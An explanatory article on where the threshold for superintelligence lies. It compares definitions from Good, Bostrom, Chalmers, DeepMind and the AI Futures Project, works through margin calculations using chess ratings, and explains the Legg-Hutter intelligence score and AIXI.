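# Where superintelligence begins: defining the threshold against human ability

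## What superintelligence means and the four parts of a threshold

Superintelligence is intelligence far above the human level across nearly all mental work. The word usually refers to artificial intelligence (AI), in which case many writers say artificial superintelligence (ASI), but the idea doesn't require a computer. It is the highest of three rough levels: narrow AI is good at one kind of task, artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do most mental tasks about as well as a person, and a superintelligence does them much better. Writers agree on that order but differ on how much better the system must be, at which tasks, and than whom, and each choice moves the threshold.

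### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the first well-known definition of superintelligence. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument depends on the word "all". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

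Good did not say how far above human ability "far" was, but he thought it would be relatively inexpensive to get there from human level. In 1962, the computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television that nobody needs a machine as intelligent as a man, since having children is an easier way to make human brains. Good agreed that a human-level machine would not be worth its cost, but replied that if engineers could build one at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice as much. He gave no calculation to support that figure.

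### Bostrom's definitions

The current term owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), written in 1997 and revised the next year, defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". These fields include scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so a machine that only calculates well does not qualify. The definition leaves open whether the intellect runs on a digital computer, a network or cultured brain tissue, and whether it has conscious experience. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but he did not regard them as intellects, and a single brain does better in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

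Eleven years later, the wording had barely changed. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short essay for the website Edge, still compared the machine with "the best human brains", now in every significant cognitive domain. The definition most people quote today comes from Bostrom's 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*. It describes a superintelligence as any intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", as quoted by AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI safety.

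The definition changed in two ways between 1998 and 2014. "Cognitive performance" replaced "smarter", so the comparison now concerns results, which an examiner can test, rather than a trait. "Humans" also replaced "the best human brains", which, read literally, could make the threshold much lower. A system that greatly outperforms an ordinary adult at everything but only equals the leading specialist in each field fails the 1998 definition. Whether it meets the 2014 definition depends on which humans the reader has in mind.

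Bostrom probably did not intend to lower the threshold. In a lecture at Gresham College in London, the AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) quoted a second formulation of Bostrom's that compares superintelligence with "the best current human minds", though Bostrom himself conceded that this formulation was vague. The safest reading is that his standard of comparison remained the best individual throughout. However, the shorter sentence, which does not specify a standard, is the one that spread.

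### Chalmers's three steps

Good and Bostrom each used one word for both passing the best human and going far beyond. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) separated the two in *The Singularity*. His "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", which he equated with superintelligence, is far above that, say at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

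He needed to distinguish AI+ from AI++ to state Good's argument properly, because its last step goes from one to the other. The argument is that there will be AI; if there is AI, there will soon be AI+; and if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++. By "soon" he meant within decades, and he allowed for "defeaters" such as a disaster or a decision to stop. Good's reasoning about machines that design machines supports the last step.

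The mouse comparison doesn't quite specify how far AI++ must exceed human intelligence. Chalmers assumed, for simplicity, that some measure assigns an intelligence value to every system. Identifying AI+ requires only a ranking, because the machine just has to come out ahead of every human. Identifying AI++ also requires measuring how far apart systems are. Suppose a mouse scores 1 and the most intelligent human scores 100. AI++ then begins at 199 if "as far beyond" means an equal difference, or at 10,000 if it means an equal ratio. Chalmers offered the mouse as an illustration and did not choose between the two.

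Superhuman general AI is a plainer name for something close to AI+. It means a system that outperforms the best human, even if only slightly, at nearly all mental tasks. Superintelligence is a higher level of ability than this.

### AGI, and narrow and general ability

The terms for levels below superintelligence are no more firmly defined. According to *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026), most accounts credit the researcher Ben Goertzel with popularising the term AGI around 2002, and he used it as a contrast to "narrow AI". Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a standard example of narrow ability because it could only play chess. AlphaZero, which mastered Go, chess and shogi, is somewhat less narrow. *AI as IA* (2025) points out that Bostrom was willing to call such systems "domain-specific" superintelligences. Without that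 qualifier, the word "superintelligence" implies generality.

Defining superintelligence as "far above AGI" leaves the threshold unclear, because researchers disagree about both the level of ability AGI requires and what "general" means. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind set the level at the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets it at a well-educated adult and proposes measuring it with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. Others require AGI to do most economically valuable work. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) list eight notions of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system performs, the variety of data it accepts and its success on tasks absent from its training. They argue that the shared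 term creates an illusion of consensus.

AGI will not match human ability evenly across skills. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because current models already surpass humans at many tasks and lack only breadth.

### Three ways to be superintelligent

Bostrom's 2014 book also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks qualitatively better. *Superintelligence 5*, reading-group notes on the book, compares the three to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better ones.

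Not everyone would count all three forms as superintelligence. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so on his terms a human mind running a thousand times faster has not become more intelligent. A *FAQ* from 1998 called the sped-up mind "weak" superintelligence and kept "strong" for qualitative superiority, because a dog's brain would not become equivalent to a human's however much it was sped up. Including the collective form also seems slightly inconsistent with Bostrom's earlier exclusion of companies. His answer in the book was partly that each form could eventually build the others, so they can reach the same results in the long run even though they differ in what they can do directly.

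### The four parts

A threshold for superintelligence has four parts, each of which the definitions above either specify or leave open. The comparison group is the humans the system competes against, such as a median adult, the best expert, a large team or all of humanity. The task set is what they compete at. The margin is how much better the system must perform. The conditions are the time, money, tools and help that each side gets.

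A threshold has to name the tasks it covers. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* recounts how the chess engine Komodo beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura in November 2020 after giving up two pawns. If superintelligence means "far better than the best human" at unspecified tasks, both Komodo and a pocket calculator qualify. Wilks gives this as the reason Bostrom had to write "many domains".

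A threshold that names a task, such as chess, also needs a comparison group. Most people have hardly played chess, so even a weak program "beats most humans". *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, an essay by the researcher Richard Ngo, argues that this phrase is not well defined for chess or coding, and therefore compares machines with experts. The threshold also needs a margin, because without one a program that beats the world champion by 51 games to 49 ranks the same as one that never loses.

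Conditions are the easiest part to forget. If the grandmaster can consult the same engine during play, most of the machine's lead disappears. Conditions can also favour the machine. In 1965, Good wrote that a program might beat a grandmaster with a memorised opening trap, which he called a hollow victory. He suggested shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game so that stored openings would be useless.

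The same problem arises at full scale. Genewein and colleagues note that people could in principle match a superintelligence at any task by inventing one and giving it the work. To rule this out, they allow the humans ten years and only the technology of 2010. Ngo's essay defines a "(t,n)-AGI" as a system that beats any group of n people working together on a task for time t, and superintelligence as roughly the case where t is one year and n is eight billion.

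| Definition | Comparison group | Task set | Margin | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | The cleverest person | All intellectual activities | "Far" | Not stated |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | "Much" | Not stated |
| Bostrom's 2014 book | "Humans" | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly" | Not stated |
| Chalmers, AI++ | The most intelligent human | One overall measure | As far as that human is beyond a mouse | Extra speed does not count |
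| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Virtually all human activities | Reliably better, and about ten times faster | Ten years, 2010 technology |
| *Clarifying and predicting AGI* | Eight billion people together | Tasks in general | Any | One year |

The blanks in the last column matter. For instance, a speed superintelligence is ahead of people only when time is limited, because a human with unlimited time would produce the same answer.

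Someone still has to choose the parts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that whoever claims success usually picks the task set, and can widen or narrow it after the results are in. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human baselines and checklists of skills are the wrong target, and that evaluators should look at how quickly a system learns new tasks. Yet its own definition still relies on a human comparison and a task set, because it starts from a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do.

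### Why the threshold matters

Forecasts depend heavily on the definition. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), highlights this 69-year gap. Part of it is reasonable, since full automation also requires employers to put the machines to work. But even with the definition held fixed, a change in wording can move an estimate by ten to fifteen years. The survey's dates are also out of date, and by early 2026 prediction markets pointed to the 2030s for AGI. Sarma and colleagues caution that better definitions would not end the argument, because people who share a definition and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

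A legal definition determines whom a statute covers, and a bad one is hard to fix. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* describes the American export controls of the 1990s, which defined a "high-performance computer" as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips improved so fast that officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade, and the controls still became less effective. Legislators who write "superintelligence" into a bill don't even have a measurable quantity like this to start from.

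Safety arguments also depend on the threshold. Good defined his machine as better than everyone at every intellectual activity, but the intelligence explosion he predicted requires superiority in only one, designing machines. A system could be bad at poetry and small talk and still set it off. AISafety.info uses the term "seed AI" for a system with enough programming ability to improve itself to superintelligence, and adds that such a system might not count as AGI at first. If that is right, people who waited for a machine to meet Good's full definition before taking precautions would be acting after the explosion had begun.

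## The margin between superhuman general AI and superintelligence

Some definitions of superintelligence require no minimum margin over the best human, so any system that outperforms everyone at nearly everything qualifies. Others set the threshold well above that level, and a few quantify the difference.

### Definitions with no margin

On one widely cited scale of AI ability, superhuman general AI and superintelligence are the same thing. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, rates systems on performance (how well they do a task compared with people) and generality (how many tasks they do that well). A Level 1 system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. Levels 2, 3 and 4 require the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who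 are literate and fluent in English. Level 5 requires outperforming 100% of humans, and the scale labels a general system at this level "Artificial Superintelligence". *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), which reproduces the scale, lists the chess engine Stockfish as a narrow Level 5 system.

Percentiles stop at 100, so this scale cannot measure how far a system exceeds the best human. A system that narrowly beats the leading specialist in every field gets the same rating as one that beats them all as easily as Stockfish beats grandmasters. The scale supports more nuanced discussion of what AI systems can do, as *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) says, but only up to Level 5. Its designers meant it to chart the path to AGI and considered the middle levels the important ones.

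The step from Level 4 to Level 5 is also larger than it looks. If a million adults have a skill, a system at the 99th percentile still loses to 10,000 of them. But a rating depends on the minimum performance over "most" tasks, a weaker requirement than Bostrom's "virtually all", so a Level 5 system could be mediocre at a sizeable minority of tasks.

*Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) sets the bar lower still with a formal, game-theoretic definition of "superhuman AGI". The system must outperform a representative rational human in at least one game and do no worse in any other, and human experts must not judge its play below average. An AI that was better than people at chess and equal to them at everything else would qualify.

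Genewein and colleagues also use ASI to mean superhuman general intelligence, and describe it as far surpassing their median-human AGI. Because that margin is measured from the median human, a system could meet the description without matching the best specialists. Their stricter test, which compares a system with coordinated experts, would exclude such a system.

A definition of superintelligence without a margin is easier to apply, because contests can rank a system against the best human, while a margin requires a measure of how far apart their abilities are, which Chalmers's mouse comparison lacked. But without a margin, "superintelligence" covers systems with very different abilities.

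### Definitions that put superintelligence higher

The physicist Anthony Aguirre distinguishes superhuman general AI from superintelligence in *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, from Keep the Future Human. He defines "full" AGI as superhuman general-purpose AI that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and can learn new skills and apply them in new fields. He calls this a very high threshold, since no single person has such a range. In his table of terms, superintelligence goes beyond this, far surpassing human capabilities in all domains and outperforming collective human expertise.

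Aguirre raised the AGI threshold partly because he thinks "human level" doesn't refer to a single level. People differ enormously at any given task, and an AI's strengths won't match theirs. AGI as he defines it is therefore already more capable than what Morris and colleagues call "Competent AGI", and close to what they call superintelligence. Someone who reads "AGI by 2030" with Aguirre's definition in mind would expect a very different machine from someone using Morris and colleagues' definition.

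He does not quantify the margin. As a bare minimum, he suggests imagining many AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed with enormous memory and excellent coordination. He adds that the lead could be in generality, quality, speed or something else. It is hard to tell how large a lead over one person he requires, because much of the difference between his two levels comes from switching the comparison from the best individual in each field to human experts collectively.

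*How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) separates its top two levels of AGI by how much they depend on people. "Superhuman AGI" can fully replace people in real-world tasks without human intervention, but people still have to put work into creating it. "Ultimate AGI", the level above, no longer depends on that work. A system could move from the first level to the second without getting any better at the tasks themselves.

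### TED-AI and a margin with a number

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has published the most exact margin. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) largely replaces the term AGI with narrower milestones. One is top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A later milestone is artificial superintelligence (ASI), for which the gap between the AI and the best humans must be "2x greater than the gap between the best humans and the median professional", again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

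"2x greater" could mean twice as large or three times as large. A formula in the notes gives the intended meaning for a related milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher, and the ASI definition refers back to that note. The system's lead over the best human must equal twice the best human's lead over the median, so an ASI is three times as far above the median professional as the best human is.

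On this definition, TED-AI only has to match the top expert, not dominate them as its name suggests. Some AI safety researchers use a stricter version, which must strictly beat top experts at virtually all tasks a person could do remotely, work at least twice as fast, and cost no more than five times as much. The experts may use only the AI tools available in January 2023, because an expert with access to the TED-AI could match it by handing it every task.

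An earlier wording required the AI to cost half as much as a human. But once AI can do nearly all mental work, wages should fall and computing prices should rise until the two cost employers about the same. An AI could then fail the test because of its own effect on prices. The current wording lets the AI cost up to five times as much as a human, which looks strange because a person who does the same work for a fifth of the price is hardly obsolete.

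Uneven ability makes the strict version harder to reach than it looks, because the system must beat experts even at its weakest tasks. By the time it does, it will probably be far ahead at most other tasks, and its lead on those may already be as large as the AI Futures Project requires of an ASI.

### The margin in chess ratings

Chess is only one task, but both people and programs have ratings in it. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human, is rated about 2,840 by the International Chess Federation (FIDE). Stockfish is rated about 3,650 on the Computer Chess Rating Lists, which volunteers compile from games between programs. There is no official figure for a median professional, but 2,500, the rating a player must reach to become a grandmaster, can stand in for one.

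The best human, Carlsen, is then rated 340 points above the median professional. A chess superintelligence must lead him by twice that, or 680 points, so it needs a rating of 2,840 + 680 = 3,520. Stockfish exceeds this by 130 points, and its lead over Carlsen is about 2.4 times Carlsen's lead over the median professional.

This result depends on using rating points as the scale. Both lists use versions of the Elo system, in which a difference of *d* points gives an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), with a draw counting as half a win. A lead of 340 points gives an expected score of 88%, and a lead of 680 gives 98%.

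Suppose instead that the scale is the expected score against the median professional. That professional scores 50% against an equal, and Carlsen scores 88%, a gap of 38 percentage points. An ASI would have to score another 76 points above Carlsen, or over 160%, which is impossible because the maximum score is 100%.

A third scale measures how many points a player wins against the median professional for every point lost. The median professional scores 1, Carlsen scores about 7, and the threshold is about 19, which corresponds to a rating of only about 3,010.

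| Reading of the definition | Threshold rating | Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the gap in rating points | 3,520 | Passes by 130 |
| Three times the gap in rating points | 3,860 | Fails by 210 |
| Twice the gap in points won per point lost | About 3,010 | Passes by about 640 |
| Twice the gap in expected score | None exists | Fails |
| Twice the gap in rating points, median professional at 2,000 | 4,520 | Fails by 870 |

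The last row reflects how the AI Futures Project defines the "median professional." It uses the hypothetical median of everyone who took the SAT, the American college admission test, if all of them had trained professionally for the task. The project chose this definition so that the bar wouldn't depend on how many people enter a profession or how good they are. Nobody knows how well SAT takers would play chess after such training. If their median were 2,000, the level of a strong club player, the threshold would rise by 1,000 points, because a weaker median widens the gap that the ASI has to double.

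The two rating lists also come from different pools of players. An Elo rating predicts results only against others in the same pool. If FIDE added 100 points to every player's rating, the predicted results would not change. Carlsen's lead over a grandmaster comes from one pool and is fairly reliable, but the gap between him and Stockfish compares ratings from two pools that have played almost no games against each other. If Stockfish's rating settled at 3,450 after enough rated games against people, it would fall 70 points short of the 3,520 threshold.

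Some tasks leave too little room for a margin over humans. A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can be superhuman at it. Chess may have the same limit at a much higher level of play. Strong programs already draw most of their games from balanced opening positions, and perfect play might never earn a rating of 4,520. A definition that requires the same relative lead at virtually all tasks will therefore exclude some systems only because the lead is impossible on some tasks, even with perfect performance.

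To put ability on a scale, the AI Futures Project converts it into standard deviations, the usual unit of spread in a population. The first step is to imagine an endless supply of human experts produced by the same process as the real ones, for example by sampling parallel Earths, and find the AI's percentile among them. The normal distribution, or bell curve, then converts that percentile into a number of standard deviations above the median. The same method works for chess, law and poetry, which have no natural unit in common.

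However, the bar then depends on the size of the human group. The best of 100 researchers is typically about 2.3 standard deviations above the median, so the superintelligent researcher must be 7.0 above it, a level that about one person in 700 billion would reach. The best of 1,000 is about 3.1 above the median, so the AI must be 9.3 above it, a level that roughly one person in 100 billion billion would reach. Both figures exceed the number of humans who have ever lived. This calculation relies on ability following a bell curve that far from the median, where there are no people to check it against.

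### A ladder without numbers

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, also use a scale whose levels describe different kinds of lead over humans. The scale applies to one domain at a time.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | Does nothing its human operators couldn't do | Chess programs in 1966, against a master |
| Infrahuman | Weaker overall, with an occasional surprising move | Chess programs in 1986 |
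| Par-human | Wins some contests and loses others | A home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | Performs like an exceptional person | Chess programs just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess programs in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice no longer improves it | Chess programs around 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | Orders of magnitude better, or wins in ways that experts don't understand | Computer arithmetic; Go programs in 2017 |
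| Optimal | Perfect play | Draughts programs in 2007 |

Efficiency is the most useful idea here because it tests a machine's lead over people without measuring the size of that lead. The test is whether the machine does better with a human adviser than alone. For years after chess programs began to beat every grandmaster, a person working with a program could still beat a program playing by itself. The programs were superhuman, but people could still see things that the programs missed. By about 2016 those mixed teams had started to lose, so the human was no longer adding anything.

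The levels don't always come in this order. Perfect play at noughts and crosses is optimal but not superhuman. A program is strongly superhuman but not efficient if most of its moves shock the world's best players, but odd blind spots lead it to make occasional mistakes that they would spot. Those blind spots matter for keeping control of an AI because a human might still use them to outwit it.

On this ladder, superhuman general AI is superhuman in nearly every domain. Superintelligence would naturally mean being strongly superhuman wherever the domain allows it. This definition avoids requiring the impossible scores in the chess example, although someone still has to judge when experts no longer understand how the machine wins.

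### A reliable lead and a large one

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, borrows the form of the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by the energy they use. His top level, AAI-5, is superintelligence. One of its requirements is a standardised margin over a group of human experts, which an examiner calculates separately for each family of related tasks. In simplified notation:

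*m* = (*a* − *h*) / (*s* / √*n*)

Here *a* is the AI's average score on the family, from 0 to 1, and *h* is the experts' average. The top of the fraction is the AI's lead. To find *s*, the examiner subtracts the experts' score from the AI's on each task and takes the standard deviation of those differences, so a large *s* means the lead varies widely from task to task. The number of tasks is *n*, and dividing *s* by √*n* gives the standard error, which estimates how far the measured lead might be off by chance.

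Chojecki suggests a threshold of *m* = 2, which roughly matches the usual 95% standard of statistical significance. He requires the AI to pass in every family. He also includes a separate condition that it pass in at least 95% of them, which he admits is redundant but keeps "as a reminder".

The margin measures how confident an examiner can be that the AI is ahead, so a tiny lead can produce a large *m* if there are enough tasks. If each game is a task that scores 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser, the program that beats the world champion by 51 games to 49 has an average lead of 0.02, and the standard deviation of the differences is almost exactly 1. After 100 games, *m* is 0.2 and the program fails. If it keeps winning at the same rate for 10,000 games, without improving, the standard error falls to 0.01, *m* reaches 2 and the program passes.

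The test can also fail an AI with a large lead, because Chojecki allows families of as few as five tasks. Suppose an AI leads the experts by 0.2 on average, a big difference on a scale from 0 to 1, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.3. With five tasks, *m* is only about 1.5, so the AI fails a test that the 51–49 program can pass.

Dividing by *s* alone would give an effect size, which measures how large the lead is and does not depend on *n*. The 51–49 program has an effect size of 0.02 however many games it plays, and the second AI has one of about 0.67. An examiner who wanted a lead that was both large and reliable could choose a minimum lead, subtract it from *a* − *h*, and divide the result by the standard error. This would test whether the AI is ahead by at least that minimum.

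One of AAI-5's other requirements is that the system's overall index rise two fixed steps above the score it had when it qualified as full AGI. In one version, each step cuts the distance to a perfect score by a factor of about 2.7, so a system that started at 0.90 would need about 0.986. But this measures the system against its own earlier score. Chojecki also lets examiners set the top of each component scale at the performance of an expert team, and any result beyond the top counts as 1. If they do, the index can't distinguish a system that equals the team from one far ahead of it.

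### What forecasters expect between the milestones

How much the margin matters in practice depends on how long AI takes to cross it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's forecast of 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to arrive at some point in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, which must match that standard in nearly every field, will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

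These dates have moved quickly. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave only a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029. The dates changed mainly because of a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems. Lifland and colleagues calculated from its figures that AI is now speeding up progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times its historical rate. Even under Kokotajlo's model, the chance of so large an effect by November 2026 had been less than 4%.

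The project's estimates for the final step, to ASI, are older and span a wider range. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that ASI would arrive within a year of the full automation of coding, and a 60% chance that it would arrive within three years. Simulations with the group's model ranged from ASI arriving within months to an intelligence explosion that fizzled out, delaying ASI until more computing power was available. The AI Futures Project also warns that its model translates skill at AI research into general ability only very roughly, and its estimates for both TED-AI and ASI depend on that translation.

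If superintelligence follows soon after superhuman general AI, the distinction may hardly matter to someone who only wants a date. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sometimes ignores it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes of a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027 and counts both an SAR and a TED-AI as examples, because he thinks an SAR would soon build the rest. By the AI Futures definitions, neither has to be an ASI. He puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, so he is less confident about that milestone than Lifland and colleagues, even though "superintelligence" sounds stronger than the term they use.

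In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a reason to expect AI to move quickly from superhuman general ability to superintelligence. In many fields, AI went from worse than a child to expert level within a few years. The gap from expert to above the top geniuses is smaller, so it should take less time to cross. In chess and Go, AI took only a few years to go from beating professionals to beating everyone. Alexander allows that shortages of computing power or limits to current methods might start to hold AI back only after it reaches human level.

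Alexander's argument covers only the distance up to the best human and slightly past it. Two board games offer weak evidence about the margin beyond that, with slow progress in chess and fast progress in Go. After Deep Blue's win in 1997, chess programs needed roughly two more decades to build a lead of 680 points. In Go, AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and by October 2017 its successor AlphaGo Zero had beaten that version by 100 games to none. The chess programs improved through steady engineering and faster computers, while AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, which is closer to what people who expect an intelligence explosion have in mind.

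### How much is "virtually all"?

Nearly every definition here contains a phrase like "virtually all tasks", but few specify what share of tasks that means. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog post *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader wrote that the definition "is useless" without a precise meaning for "virtually", and compared it to a forecast of when spaceships will travel at "almost" the speed of light. The energy needed grows without limit as a ship approaches that speed, and reaching 99% of it takes about 50% more energy than reaching 98%.

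The comparison is fair if the last few tasks are the hardest, and they may well be. But the complaint omits the figure given in the notes to the project's own model. A TED-AI must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. An ASI must do the same at the higher standard.

Counting jobs rather than tasks makes this stricter than it sounds. Suppose every job consists of 50 different tasks, and an AI can do 99% of all tasks, with its failures spread randomly across jobs. It could then do every task in only about 60% of jobs. To automate 95% of jobs completely, it would have to do about 99.9% of tasks. If its failures were concentrated in a few occupations, a much lower share would be enough. "95%" can therefore describe quite different systems, depending on whether it counts jobs or tasks and how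 the failures are distributed.

Some of the missing tasks may not deserve much weight. An engineer in the computer chip supply chain may know things about one plant that no AI has had a chance to learn. If the definition of TED-AI is read literally, enough people like this could keep a system from qualifying long after it had overtaken humans at everything important. The definition could instead exclude narrow experience of a specific job, or count a task as covered if the AI could learn it from the engineer in, say, a month.

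*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that definitions of this kind also don't settle whether performance that people have coaxed out of a system is enough, or whether the system must work on its own. The paper gives the best defence of leaving the wording loose, which is that if a system does expert-grade work across a wide range of paid jobs, insisting on further criteria can look like "metaphysics obstructing an obvious practical fact". That defence works for a system with a few trivial gaps, but it is much weaker when the gaps include something that other work depends on, such as noticing one's own mistakes.

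## Which tasks count when abilities are uneven

Whether a gap in a system's abilities keeps it from being a superintelligence depends on which tasks count and how much weight each gets. Some task sets list abilities that people already have. The widest includes every task a computer could generate.

*A Definition of AGI* divides mental ability into ten areas, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and gives each one 10% of the total. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, with zero for storing long-term memories. A later system could score 90% overall with the same zero, and it would be unable to retain anything it learned on the job.

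Bostrom doesn't list the domains he means by "virtually all domains of interest", and Genewein and colleagues don't list theirs for "virtually all tasks and domains of human interest". Applying either phrase means counting tasks, and the count depends on how someone divides them up. Suppose a system beats people in nine domains out of ten, or 90%. If a second examiner splits the tenth domain into 21 tasks, and the system falls short at all of them, it beats people at nine tasks out of 30, or 30%. Neither division is obviously wrong. Persuasion could be one task or dozens, since a system that is excellent at changing strangers' stated opinions might be poor at changing what they do.

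### The Legg-Hutter score

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid choosing among human tasks. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they wrote that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned this definition into a formula that covers every computable environment.

In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. The reward shows how well the agent is doing, so each environment has its own goal. In their Two Coins Game, for instance, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and a correct guess pays $1. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent should notice and change its guess.

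The Legg-Hutter score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set *E*. The symbols mean:

- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses its next action from what has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, including its goal.
- *E* is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
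- *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a "reference machine", a general-purpose computer that someone has to choose.
- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program halves it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments, and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter favoured simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but 58 would be wrong on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the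 wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. If that objection is right, the formula needs another basis for its weights, and the choice matters a great deal.

Suppose there are only three tasks. The agent must find out which of two buttons gives a reward, repeat a pattern of button presses, and win a board game. On the first reference machine, the shortest programs for these tasks take 2, 4 and 6 bits, far fewer than real tasks would need. The second machine has the board game's rules built in, so the game's shortest program takes only 2 bits, but the one for the two-button task takes 6.

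| Task | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward | Weight on first machine | Weight on second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two buttons | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1/4 | 1/64 |
| Pattern | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Board game | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1/64 | 1/4 |
| **Score on first machine** | **0.272** | **0.195** | | |
| **Score on second machine** | **0.108** | **0.266** | | |

On the first machine, Agent A scores 0.9/4 + 0.7/16 + 0.2/64 = 0.272, which puts it ahead of Agent B. On the second machine, Agent B is well ahead, although neither agent has changed.

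Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way, but they expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, because switching machines lengthens any program by at most the fixed number of bits needed to make one machine simulate the other. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. The machines in the proofs are contrived, and the paper calls them unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine, so a score of, say, 0.6 is meaningful only if the reference machine is specified.

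The weights also mean that individual human skills have almost no effect on the score. If the shortest program for chess took 1,000 bits, chess would have a weight of about 10^−301. Legg and Hutter concluded that Deep Blue scores lower than a very basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation. Medicine and engineering would have tiny weights too. A system that learned them well would score highly only because the same learning ability helps it with simpler tasks.

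### AIXI and the missing threshold

The agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score is AIXI. Hutter defined AIXI before he and Legg published the score, and they derived the score from AIXI's equations, which is why AIXI ranks highest.

AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the one it is in, and initially gives simpler hypotheses higher probability. After each observation and reward, it raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted them well and lowers the rest. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected total reward across all the hypotheses. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because learning which environment it is in often leads to more reward later.

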